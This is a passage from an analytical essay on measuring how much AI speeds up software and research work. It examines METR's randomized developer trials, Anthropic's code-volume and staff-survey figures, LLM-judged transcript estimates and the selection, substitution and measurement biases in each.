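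The discount applied to such code can determine whether a laboratory appears to have doubled its researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, which gives an uplift of 2.83 (the square root of eight) if the new code is as good as the old. He settled on an uplift of about 2.5 after allowing for AI speeding up important code less. A colleague, Nate Rush, thought this put too much weight on one metric. Rush argued that if AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half of the code has very little value, real code output has risen closer to 2.5 times. The same formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

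### New work that is worth a lot

Tasks that people do only because of AI can still be valuable. If someone never did a task before AI, that shows only that they thought it was worth less than the effort it would have taken. If it would have taken a year, or nobody knew how to do it, the task may be worth a great deal. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro proved a statement about sets of whole numbers that Paul Erdős and two co-authors had posed in 1966. The problem had remained open despite mathematicians' interest, and one specialist had worked on it for years.

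METR acknowledges in its survey report that speed measures can miss how AI makes more valuable tasks possible. The 27% of Claude-assisted work that Anthropic's staff would not otherwise have done may include both these more valuable tasks and less valuable ones. An analyst who excludes all such work measures only the uplift on old tasks, which is a lower bound in METR's theory.

Evidence on what people do with the extra software is mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Cadillac tasks would produce this pattern, but Demirer and colleagues instead attribute it to people being unable to review, finish and ship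 software as fast as AI can write it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

Bottlenecks explain the drop from code to releases well. They explain less well why the additional apps that were released did not increase total app use. However, users have limited time for apps, so even a valuable new app may take its users from an old one.

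### From conversations to the whole economy

The problem becomes larger when economists use time savings on individual tasks to estimate gains for a country. In November 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from the company's chatbot and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

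Tamkin and McCrory tested these estimates in two ways. First, they reworded the instructions, and Claude's answers stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Second, they had Claude predict how long 1,000 software tasks took, using tasks whose actual times developers had recorded. Claude's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, but Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. This second test covered only how long tasks take, so it provides little evidence about how much time AI saved in the conversations.

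To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each US occupation. They weighted each task by its share of workers' time and by the occupation's share of total wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They then added up the weighted logarithms of the speedups, a method based on Hulten's theorem. For changes this large, the method amounts to assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on each task. METR gives a simplified version of the calculation. Claude is in regular use for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages, so a fivefold speedup on those tasks gives an output gain of around 17% (0.11 × ln 5). Tamkin and McCrory's full calculation, spread over the ten years they allowed for AI to reach the whole economy, would add 1.8 percentage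 points a year to US productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate.

METR thinks the result is probably too high, although weights from old tasks might be expected to make it too low. The five-fold speedup comes from particular requests but is weighted by whole O*NET categories, and within a category people can shift towards whatever AI does best.

One O*NET category covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. An office worker might spend ten hours a week on it, including one hour on routine memos that AI writes five times faster. With AI, the worker still spends ten hours a week on this category, but three of them now go to memos because they are so easy to produce. An analyst who sees a fivefold speedup and an unchanged ten hours would apply the speedup to all ten hours. But AI would have cut the original ten hours of work only to 9.2, a speedup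 of 1.09 times. METR concludes that if enough work shifts this way, even an enormous speedup on the observed tasks is compatible with a tiny increase in value.

Windfall Trust objects that O*NET tasks are already narrow, and that chatbots can do METR's examples, translation and memo-writing, from start to finish. The objection to the examples is fair, but a category that includes both memos and financial statements still leaves plenty of room for shifting. METR has not measured how much shifting occurs.

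Tamkin and McCrory acknowledged that they could not see how long people spent checking or correcting Claude's work after the conversation ended. They noted that randomised trials had mostly found smaller savings, including one case where using AI made the work take longer. They also acknowledged that they had no real-world data to check the time savings against, and that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with most. Their calculation left out future improvements in AI, which they said could make the eventual gain much larger.

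In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations. After it scaled down the gains to account for tasks Claude fails, the estimate fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for chatbot use, and to 1.0 for companies that build on its models directly. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points if the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another ($\sigma = 0.5$) and 2.2 to 2.6 if they are easier to substitute ($\sigma = 1.5$). The cutoff for excluding rare tasks mattered even more. Anthropic chose its cutoff because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, and including every task with at least 15 conversations would have given roughly 5 points a year. None of these versions addresses METR's objection, because they all apply a single speedup to each O*NET task.

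### Asking people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. One question was about speed, and three were directly about value. For example, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire.

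The median reported speed gain was 3 times. Median reported value gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put their value gain a year earlier at 1.3 times and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

Reported gains in speed were larger than reported gains in value, as METR had predicted, but METR had expected a bigger gap, with more cases like the website. The value figures are also not very reliable. Two questions that should have produced nearly equivalent answers did not. METR also reviewed the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. It could look at public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

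The sample is far from representative. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People who finish a long survey about AI may well have unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average.

METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their speedup by about 40 percentage points, which may have made their own estimates more realistic or pushed them too low. AI may also suit their work less well, or they may have fewer chances to move to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff were more realistic, which would mean that the other groups overestimated their gains.

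## Why records of AI-assisted work overstate the gain

Transcripts, counts of code and people's own estimates are easy to collect, but they usually suggest larger gains from AI than randomised trials have found. Part of the difference comes from task selection and part from task substitution. The rest is measurement error, because someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and these guesses tend to be too high.

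These causes are worth separating because fixing one does little to fix the others. Better guesses about hours, for example, would not add the missing tasks to the record.

### Seven people's transcripts

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced the month before. For each person on each day, Deng calculated a time savings factor, which is the estimated hours the tasks would take without AI, divided by the hours the person spent on them with AI.

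To estimate the hours with AI, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents at once.

Two language models produced the estimate of how many hours the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done in each session but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. Deng instructed it to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Without this instruction, fixing the agent's mistakes would have counted as time saved.

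The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the finished pull requests and issues. On average, the judge came within a factor of two or three of the human figure, and the logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. That correlation is strong, but it cannot reveal a consistent bias, because doubling all the judge's estimates would leave it unchanged while doubling every time savings factor.

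The judge gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a session as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it could count work that the user later undid. And its estimates were for a generic experienced engineer, whereas staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would be quicker. Deng also asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, and all their answers were below the estimates from their transcripts. People tend to overrate AI's help, which suggests that the judge's even higher figures were too high, although METR's staff know about that tendency and may have corrected for it.

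The ten-minute windows both overstate and understate working time. One short message counts as ten minutes of work, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing counts as zero.

Deng could check only one person's work for substitution, and it was large there. That person would not have done 3.5 of their eight pull requests without AI, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without it.

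A single big job of this kind can distort the average for a whole team. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes cut those errors by a factor of a thousand, but the company says the work would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a team of 50 spends 8,000 hours in a month on AI-assisted work that would have taken 24,000 hours by hand, a factor of 3. The fixes would add four years, or about 8,000 hours, to the time needed by hand. If they took little of anyone's time, that one job would raise the team's factor to nearly 4.

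This table shows how the three causes combine for a hypothetical person who works eight hours, five of them with Claude Code, and whose transcripts show a factor of 10. The 47% comes from Deng's data, and the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Work done, in hours without AI | Hours spent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts as the judge reads them | 50 | 5 | 10× |
| Correct the judge, whose estimates are 1.5 times too long | 33.3 | 5 | 6.7× |
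| Remove the 47% that the person would not have done without AI | 17.7 | 5 | 3.5× |
| Add three hours of other work, with no speedup | 20.7 | 8 | 2.6× |

The estimate in the third row is harsh because it assigns no value to the extra work. Selection makes the smallest difference here because this person uses Claude Code for most of the day. For someone who used it for one hour in eight, selection would make the largest difference.

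Deng calls the time savings factor a "soft upper bound" on a person's uplift, both on the tasks they did with Claude Code and across all their work. The bound is soft because there could be exceptions. Someone who gained even more from using a chatbot for other work might have a larger overall gain than their coding transcripts suggest, though Deng doubts this was true of anyone in the study.

The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. Working on several tasks in parallel can save time, but people may also fill the extra sessions with less valuable tasks, and the transcripts don't show which happened.

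Deng considers the method accurate enough to distinguish gains of 1, 10 and 100 times. But the debate over AI developers is mostly about whether the gain is closer to 1.5 or 4 times, and a judge that is often wrong by a factor of two or three cannot answer that question.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to finished code. OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository. Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours evenly among the days the contributor committed code for that pull request, and added up each person's hours for each day.

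No one can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so a daily total above that suggests that AI did much of the work.

| Quarter | Days with code from a core contributor | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

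Epoch AI's summary compares the share of days that passed the mark in the first quarter, 2%, with the share in the last, 8%. The 2% represents only two days. In the second quarter, three out of 422 days passed the mark, and the share rose more than tenfold from then to the last quarter.

This design avoids one form of selection because merged code includes what contributors wrote by hand, but it introduces another by counting only the days on which a contributor committed code. Suppose an engineer spends four eight-hour days planning and reviewing without AI, and on the fifth has agents write code that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The data would include only the fifth day, with five times the normal output. Over the whole week, the engineer did 72 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a gain of 1.8 times.

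The hour estimates are uncertain. The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. One model could therefore estimate 12 hours for a day's work that another puts at 30. When Epoch AI reran 20 pull requests with more reasoning, the estimates changed by about 10%, but this tested their consistency, not their accuracy. Epoch AI also warns that METR's human checks do not apply to its estimates, because its judges read code changes rather than full transcripts.

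The rise over time is more trustworthy than the level in any one quarter if the judges' errors stayed about the same, but those errors may have changed. If agents write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and the judges overrate the difficulty of longer code, the error grows as agents write more of the code. Epoch AI did instruct the models to judge difficulty and not length.

Even with perfect estimates, substitution would remain, so Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved.

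### Eight times as much code

The eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reports is based on a count, so it does not depend on anyone's guess about hours. *When AI builds itself* gives the baseline for that rise as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the same output a smaller multiple of it.

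Anthropic says that eight almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. It also says it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason for padding. But if an agent uses more lines than a person would for the same job, the line count rises without anyone intending it.

Thomas Kwa's note from July 2026 is the most careful attempt to turn this count into an uplift. Kwa estimates how much faster researchers would have to work at everything, without AI, to match what they now produce with it. He treats research output $Y$ as a combination of code, $q_n$, and everything else, $q_o$, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

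$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the share of time that coding took before AI. This is a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the best use of time keeps coding at the same share $\beta$ however fast coding becomes. If AI speeds up only coding, the amount of code rises by a factor of $M$, the rest of the output stays the same, and total output rises by a factor of $M^{\beta}$. Kwa's figure of 2.83 follows from $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

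The exponent $\beta$ corrects for selection. The code count covers only the part of the job that AI helps with most, and $\beta$ is the share of researchers' time which that part took. If coding took a third of their time, eight times the code would mean an uplift of 2, and if it took two-thirds, the uplift would be 4. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

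The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, matters much less. This may seem odd, because in the ten-task example it moved the answer from 1.22 to 1.58. There, however, we knew $g$, the speedup per hour of coding. Kwa knows only $M$, the rise in total code, which also depends on how much time people now spend coding. If they divide their time in the most productive way, the share they spend coding becomes $\beta\,(g/U)^{\sigma-1}$, where $U$ is the uplift. Dividing by the old share $\beta$ and multiplying by $g$ gives the rise in code:

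$$M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Kwa set $M$ to 8 and solved for the other quantities.

| $\sigma$ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, people stop coding once they have enough. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time for everything else. If extra code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough for the eightfold rise. The uplift is similar in both cases. Kwa considers values of $\sigma$ below 0.5 implausible because researchers would have to code more than 23 times faster while spending less than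 17% of their time on it.

### Corrections to the eightfold figure

AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than it speeds up code that a large experiment depends on. Kwa therefore built a second version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and sets the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, the eightfold rise implies speedups of 22.6 times for low-stakes code and 2.8 times for high-stakes code. The uplift falls to 2.49 because most of the additional lines are low-stakes. Across the range of shares Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

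The next correction is for verbosity, which is plain measurement error. In METR's first trial, ten developers added more lines of code on tasks where AI was allowed than on tasks where it wasn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the increase in code from eight times to about 4.4 times and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

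Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones, but he adds that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

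These corrections also weaken the model's most attractive feature, which is that the uplift barely depends on $\sigma$, the measure of how well code can replace other work. This holds when $M$ is near $e^2$, or about 7.4, and eight happens to be close to that. The more one discounts the code, the more $\sigma$ matters. With 4.4 times the code, the simple version of the model gives an uplift of 1.97 for $\sigma = 2$ and 2.23 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With Nate Rush's guess of about 2.5 times as much real code, it gives 1.45 and 1.72.

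Rush also questions whose code the figure counts. Anthropic describes it as the output of the typical engineer, but according to Kwa it is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few people who run many agents could raise it greatly. Kwa also acknowledges that if the rise is concentrated in jobs outside research, it is weaker evidence about the speed of research.

Everything so far assumes that researchers divide their time so as to produce the most valuable research. Kwa calls this assumption "somewhat dubious", since coding with AI can be fun. Suppose AI makes coding five times faster, and a researcher who used to spend half the day coding now spends 80% of it coding because they enjoy it. Their code output is 5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 8 times what it was, the same rise that Anthropic reports. But the time left for everything else has fallen from 50% of the day to 20%, so their other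 output is 0.4 times what it was. By the Cobb–Douglas formula, their total output is $\sqrt{8 \times 0.4}$, or 1.79, times what it was. Someone who saw only the code and assumed the researcher divided their time in the most valuable way would calculate 2.83. If the researcher had still spent half the day coding, the uplift would have been 2.24.

A record of how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help to tell these cases apart.

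Some of Kwa's simplifications make his estimate too high, but his assumption that AI does nothing for work other than coding lowers it. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times more productive, his estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, he thinks the figure would be below 2 only if verbosity, barely useful code or badly spent time had very large effects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results suggest more caution. They found that coding activity rose by up to 180%, a factor of 2.8. Kwa's simplest formula would turn that into an uplift of 1.67, but releases rose by a factor of only 1.3. Matching that figure would require an exponent of about 0.25 instead of 0.5, and with that exponent an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 1.7. The comparison is rough, because a release is not a unit of value and a research laboratory may have different bottlenecks from the developers in that study. But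 the study is one of the few to measure both code and a later stage of output, and most of the increase in coding activity did not carry through to releases.

### What 130 researchers said

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

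That last condition deals with the most obvious form of substitution, since respondents were supposed to leave out side projects such as a personal app or a decorative dashboard. An accurate answer would be close to the uplift on old tasks, the lowest of METR's three measures. Taken literally, the poll result is therefore a stronger claim than the eightfold rise in code.

The condition is less effective against substitution within a project. A researcher who would have studied the same question anyway may now run extra checks, draw more plots and write more tests, and could count all of these as output.

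People asked about the effect of AI may not think of their whole week. They may remember the afternoon when an agent finished two days of work and forget the meetings. By Amdahl's law, a true fourfold gain on a fixed set of tasks requires that the parts AI does not speed up used to take no more than a quarter of the time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves ten hours for meetings, conversations, waiting for experiments, and any thinking and reading that AI does not speed up. If these took the full ten hours, AI would have to do everything else instantly.

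Respondents also had to imagine working without AI, which some had not done for a long time. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the fourfold figure soon after Anthropic first published it, mainly because nobody outside the company could tell what it meant. It could mean that AI assistance is as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times faster at everything, including meetings. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration and estimated it, with low confidence, at about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. The figure could also mean an uplift on new tasks, so that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This could be true even if the first interpretation is false.

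Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it. He would also rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. Choosing those employees would reduce confusion, but people who have thought hard about AI's effect on research may also use it differently from their colleagues.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate their gains. It did not say how much lower, and it still finds the overall claim plausible. Colleagues' estimates can also differ widely. In an earlier survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6, estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

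Anthropic has since published less of this kind of evidence. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives no new survey figure. Anthropic says there that it publishes only limited information about its internal measures, for competitive reasons, and refers readers to the essay containing the poll. As in June, it concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, and it said most of the acceleration was in engineering work.

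By the autumn, Anthropic's position had shifted. It wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

That assessment allows a rough check on the staff estimates, because METR measured the acceleration from benchmark results. Greenblatt suggests that if labour becomes $X$ times faster, AI progress becomes about $\tfrac{2}{3}X^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$ times faster. The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power, and the added third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which would take a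 labour acceleration of about 4.2. But as Lorica notes, METR's estimate of the acceleration drops from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. The same calculation then gives a labour acceleration of about 2.

Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, so even that range is too narrow. It also describes October, when Anthropic's staff had better models than in March. Still, it makes 1.55 look low for the autumn, and it means that a fourfold gain was probably an overestimate in March but may soon have stopped being one.

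## Why trials can understate the gain when participants choose the tasks

Unlike the transcript studies, trials don't require anyone to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, because participants do some of their tasks without it and record the time. But participants who bring their own tasks can also withhold some. METR has run two such trials with open-source developers, one in early 2025 and one that began in August 2025.

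### What the coin toss protects

As in the ten-task example, tossing a coin for each submitted task makes the tasks where AI is allowed comparable, on average, to those where it isn't. The developer decides whether to join the trial and which tasks to submit before the toss, so these decisions can't make the two groups unequal, but they do determine which developers and tasks the result applies to. After the toss, the developer decides which tasks to finish, and this can make the groups unequal. On tasks where AI is allowed, the developer also decides whether to use it.

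### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The developers listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Of the 246 tasks they completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. Where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

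To compare the times, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The percentage change in time due to AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$. Including the forecast corrects for one group happening to get longer tasks, which did occur: the raw averages differed by 34%, and the corrected figure is 19%.

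Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting 39% less time and machine-learning researchers 38% less.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. This suggests the developers had a fair idea of which tasks were long, even though they were wrong about how AI would affect the time each task took.

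Several participants have tried to explain why AI felt fast. Some told METR that work with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. One wrote that getting an agent to write repetitive tests was a more engaging game than writing them by hand, though probably no quicker. Burckhardt, in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, described another participating project's experience with the question "Feeling fast, but working slow?"

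The models in this trial are now several generations old, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters for task selection, because participants choose which tasks to submit based on how fast they think AI is.

### Which tasks entered the early trial

Participants called the trial's tasks completely standard for their projects, but Becker and colleagues had asked them to split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks where possible. One developer described the tasks as their usual ones, "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which are part of maintaining a project.

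Becker and colleagues could not tell whether using small, clearly defined tasks made AI look more or less helpful. Such tasks tend to suit AI, but an expert with five years on the project also needs the least help with them.

One of the 16 developers later gave two reasons for leaving tasks out of the study. If a task was important or daunting enough, they did not want to risk having to do it without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work on something new because it was hard to write up as a neat item for the study, even though AI might have sped it up more. Higher pay might have persuaded this developer to risk the daunting tasks, but it would not have made the open-ended ones easier to write up.

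Participants withheld tasks even in the trial where AI slowed most of them down. The developers' forecasts offer a partial test of whether those missing tasks explain the slowdown. The forecasts were too optimistic at every level, but the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank, and AI did not slow developers down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, 33% or more. If the withheld tasks also had high forecasts, leaving them out made AI look worse than it was.

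But even the tasks with the best forecasts took as long with AI as without it. If the withheld tasks were a fifth of the work and had the same result, including them would have reduced the slowdown from 19% to about 15%. The overall result would have been a gain only if the withheld tasks suited AI much better than the best of the submitted ones. That is possible for large new projects, which METR did not test.

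### Permission to use AI

The developers were free to ignore AI, so the slowdown shows that they often misjudged when to use it. Quentin Anthony, a participant whose time fell by 38%, blamed the way developers approach the tools, saying that people treat them "more like a magic bullet" (The Decoder, *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster*, 2025). Several participants said being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI, although their slowdown was not clearly different from that of developers who used it as they normally would.

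In screen recordings, developers never prompted a model in about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI in about 6% of the tasks where it was forbidden. Permission therefore raised use by about 78 percentage points. If permission affects completion time only by changing whether developers use AI, we can divide its effect (in logarithms) by 0.78 to estimate what economists call the effect on compliers, which here are the tasks where permission led somebody to use AI. Those tasks would take about 25% longer. This estimate is rough because it comes from about 100 recordings and because developers used AI autocomplete on nearly all the allowed tasks, including those where they never prompted a model.

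*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks, and checking whether compliance differs between conditions. METR's first trial would narrowly meet that example threshold.

### Unfinished tasks

If people abandon more of the tasks randomly assigned to one group than to the other, the comparison between the groups is biased. Suppose each group has ten tasks. Without AI, nine of them take two hours each and one takes 12, and AI halves the time for all ten. The average is three hours without AI and 1.5 with it, so AI cuts the time by 50%. If the developer gives up on the 12-hour task when it is assigned to the group without AI, that group's average falls to two hours, and AI seems to cut the time by only 25%.

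Adjusting for forecast times corrects this if the developer had forecast 12 hours, but not if the developer forecast two hours and gave up when the task took longer.

This mattered little in the early trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was 21% among those who completed everything. They also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues asked about the dropped tasks, reviewed them by hand, and concluded that the ban on AI was not why developers dropped them.

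### The late-2025 trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It kept the first trial's design but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

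| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% longer |

Using the same measure as the other sections, the central estimates of uplift in time for late 2025 are 1.22 for the returning developers and 1.04 for the new ones. Both intervals include 1, which means no effect, and they overlap so much that the two groups may not differ.

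METR published the later results as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means *less* time, and this has led to at least one serious misreading. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) list the early result as −19%, where the minus sign means slower, and the later one as −18%. They conclude that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, warns about claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, since METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable answer. 18% is also the wrong figure for productivity, because finishing in 18% less time means getting 22% more done per hour.

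Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, attribute the problem mainly to developers who would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. One of the original participants felt torn about returning because they wanted to help but liked AI too much. The 30% to 50% of surveyed developers who were withholding tasks gave the same reason. The withheld tasks could still be a small share of all tasks if each of these developers withheld only a few.

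One participant said they avoided tasks that "AI can finish … in just 2 hours" but that would take 20 hours without AI. Submitting such a task means an even chance of working 18 extra hours, or nine on average. The cut in pay made this less attractive. If the developer values an hour at $100, those nine hours leave them $450 better off at $150 an hour, but $450 worse off at $50 an hour. METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

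This makes the two trials hard to compare. Even if AI had not improved, lower pay could have changed which people and tasks entered the second trial.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Economists have a standard way to handle unequal completion. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, applied it to a case where completion was more unequal.

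In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, 194 people in each condition were due to write a document on their own, but only 123 did so in one condition and 87 in the other. A method that the economist David Lee published in 2009 discards the surplus of 36 documents from the larger group. It estimates the effect twice, once without the best 36 and once without the worst 36, and the true effect on people who would have finished in either condition should lie between the two estimates. In METR's case, an analyst would discard the surplus of finished tasks from the side with AI, removing the slowest for one estimate and the fastest for the other. This assumes that permission to use AI never makes anyone less likely to finish.

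### How far off the estimate might be

METR argues that its late-2025 result is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. The developers who expected the most from AI did not take part, and those who did take part withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time. METR adds that this selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

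The table shows roughly how large the new developers' time saving could be with the withheld tasks included. The calculation assumes that their 4% saving is a change in total hours and that 40% of developers withheld tasks, the middle of METR's range. The figures for how much work those developers withheld (in hours without AI) and how much time AI would have saved on it are invented.

| Share of their work that withholding developers kept out | If AI halves the time on it | If AI cuts the time by 90% |
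|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% less time (1.08×) | 11% less time (1.12×) |
| 50% | 13% less time (1.15×) | 21% less time (1.27×) |

Because of the withheld tasks, the true saving could be several times as large as the measured one, but it could not plausibly amount to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

The developer with the 20-hour tasks expected a 90% saving, but developers overestimate how much time AI saves. In the first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, while participants believed afterwards that AI had cut the time by 20%. The actual ratio of time with AI to time without it was therefore about 1.5 times what they believed (1.19 divided by 0.80). If the same error applied here, each 20-hour task would take three hours with AI instead of the expected two, which is still an 85% saving. Tasks with such extreme forecasts may well be good ones for AI even if the forecasts are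 much too optimistic.

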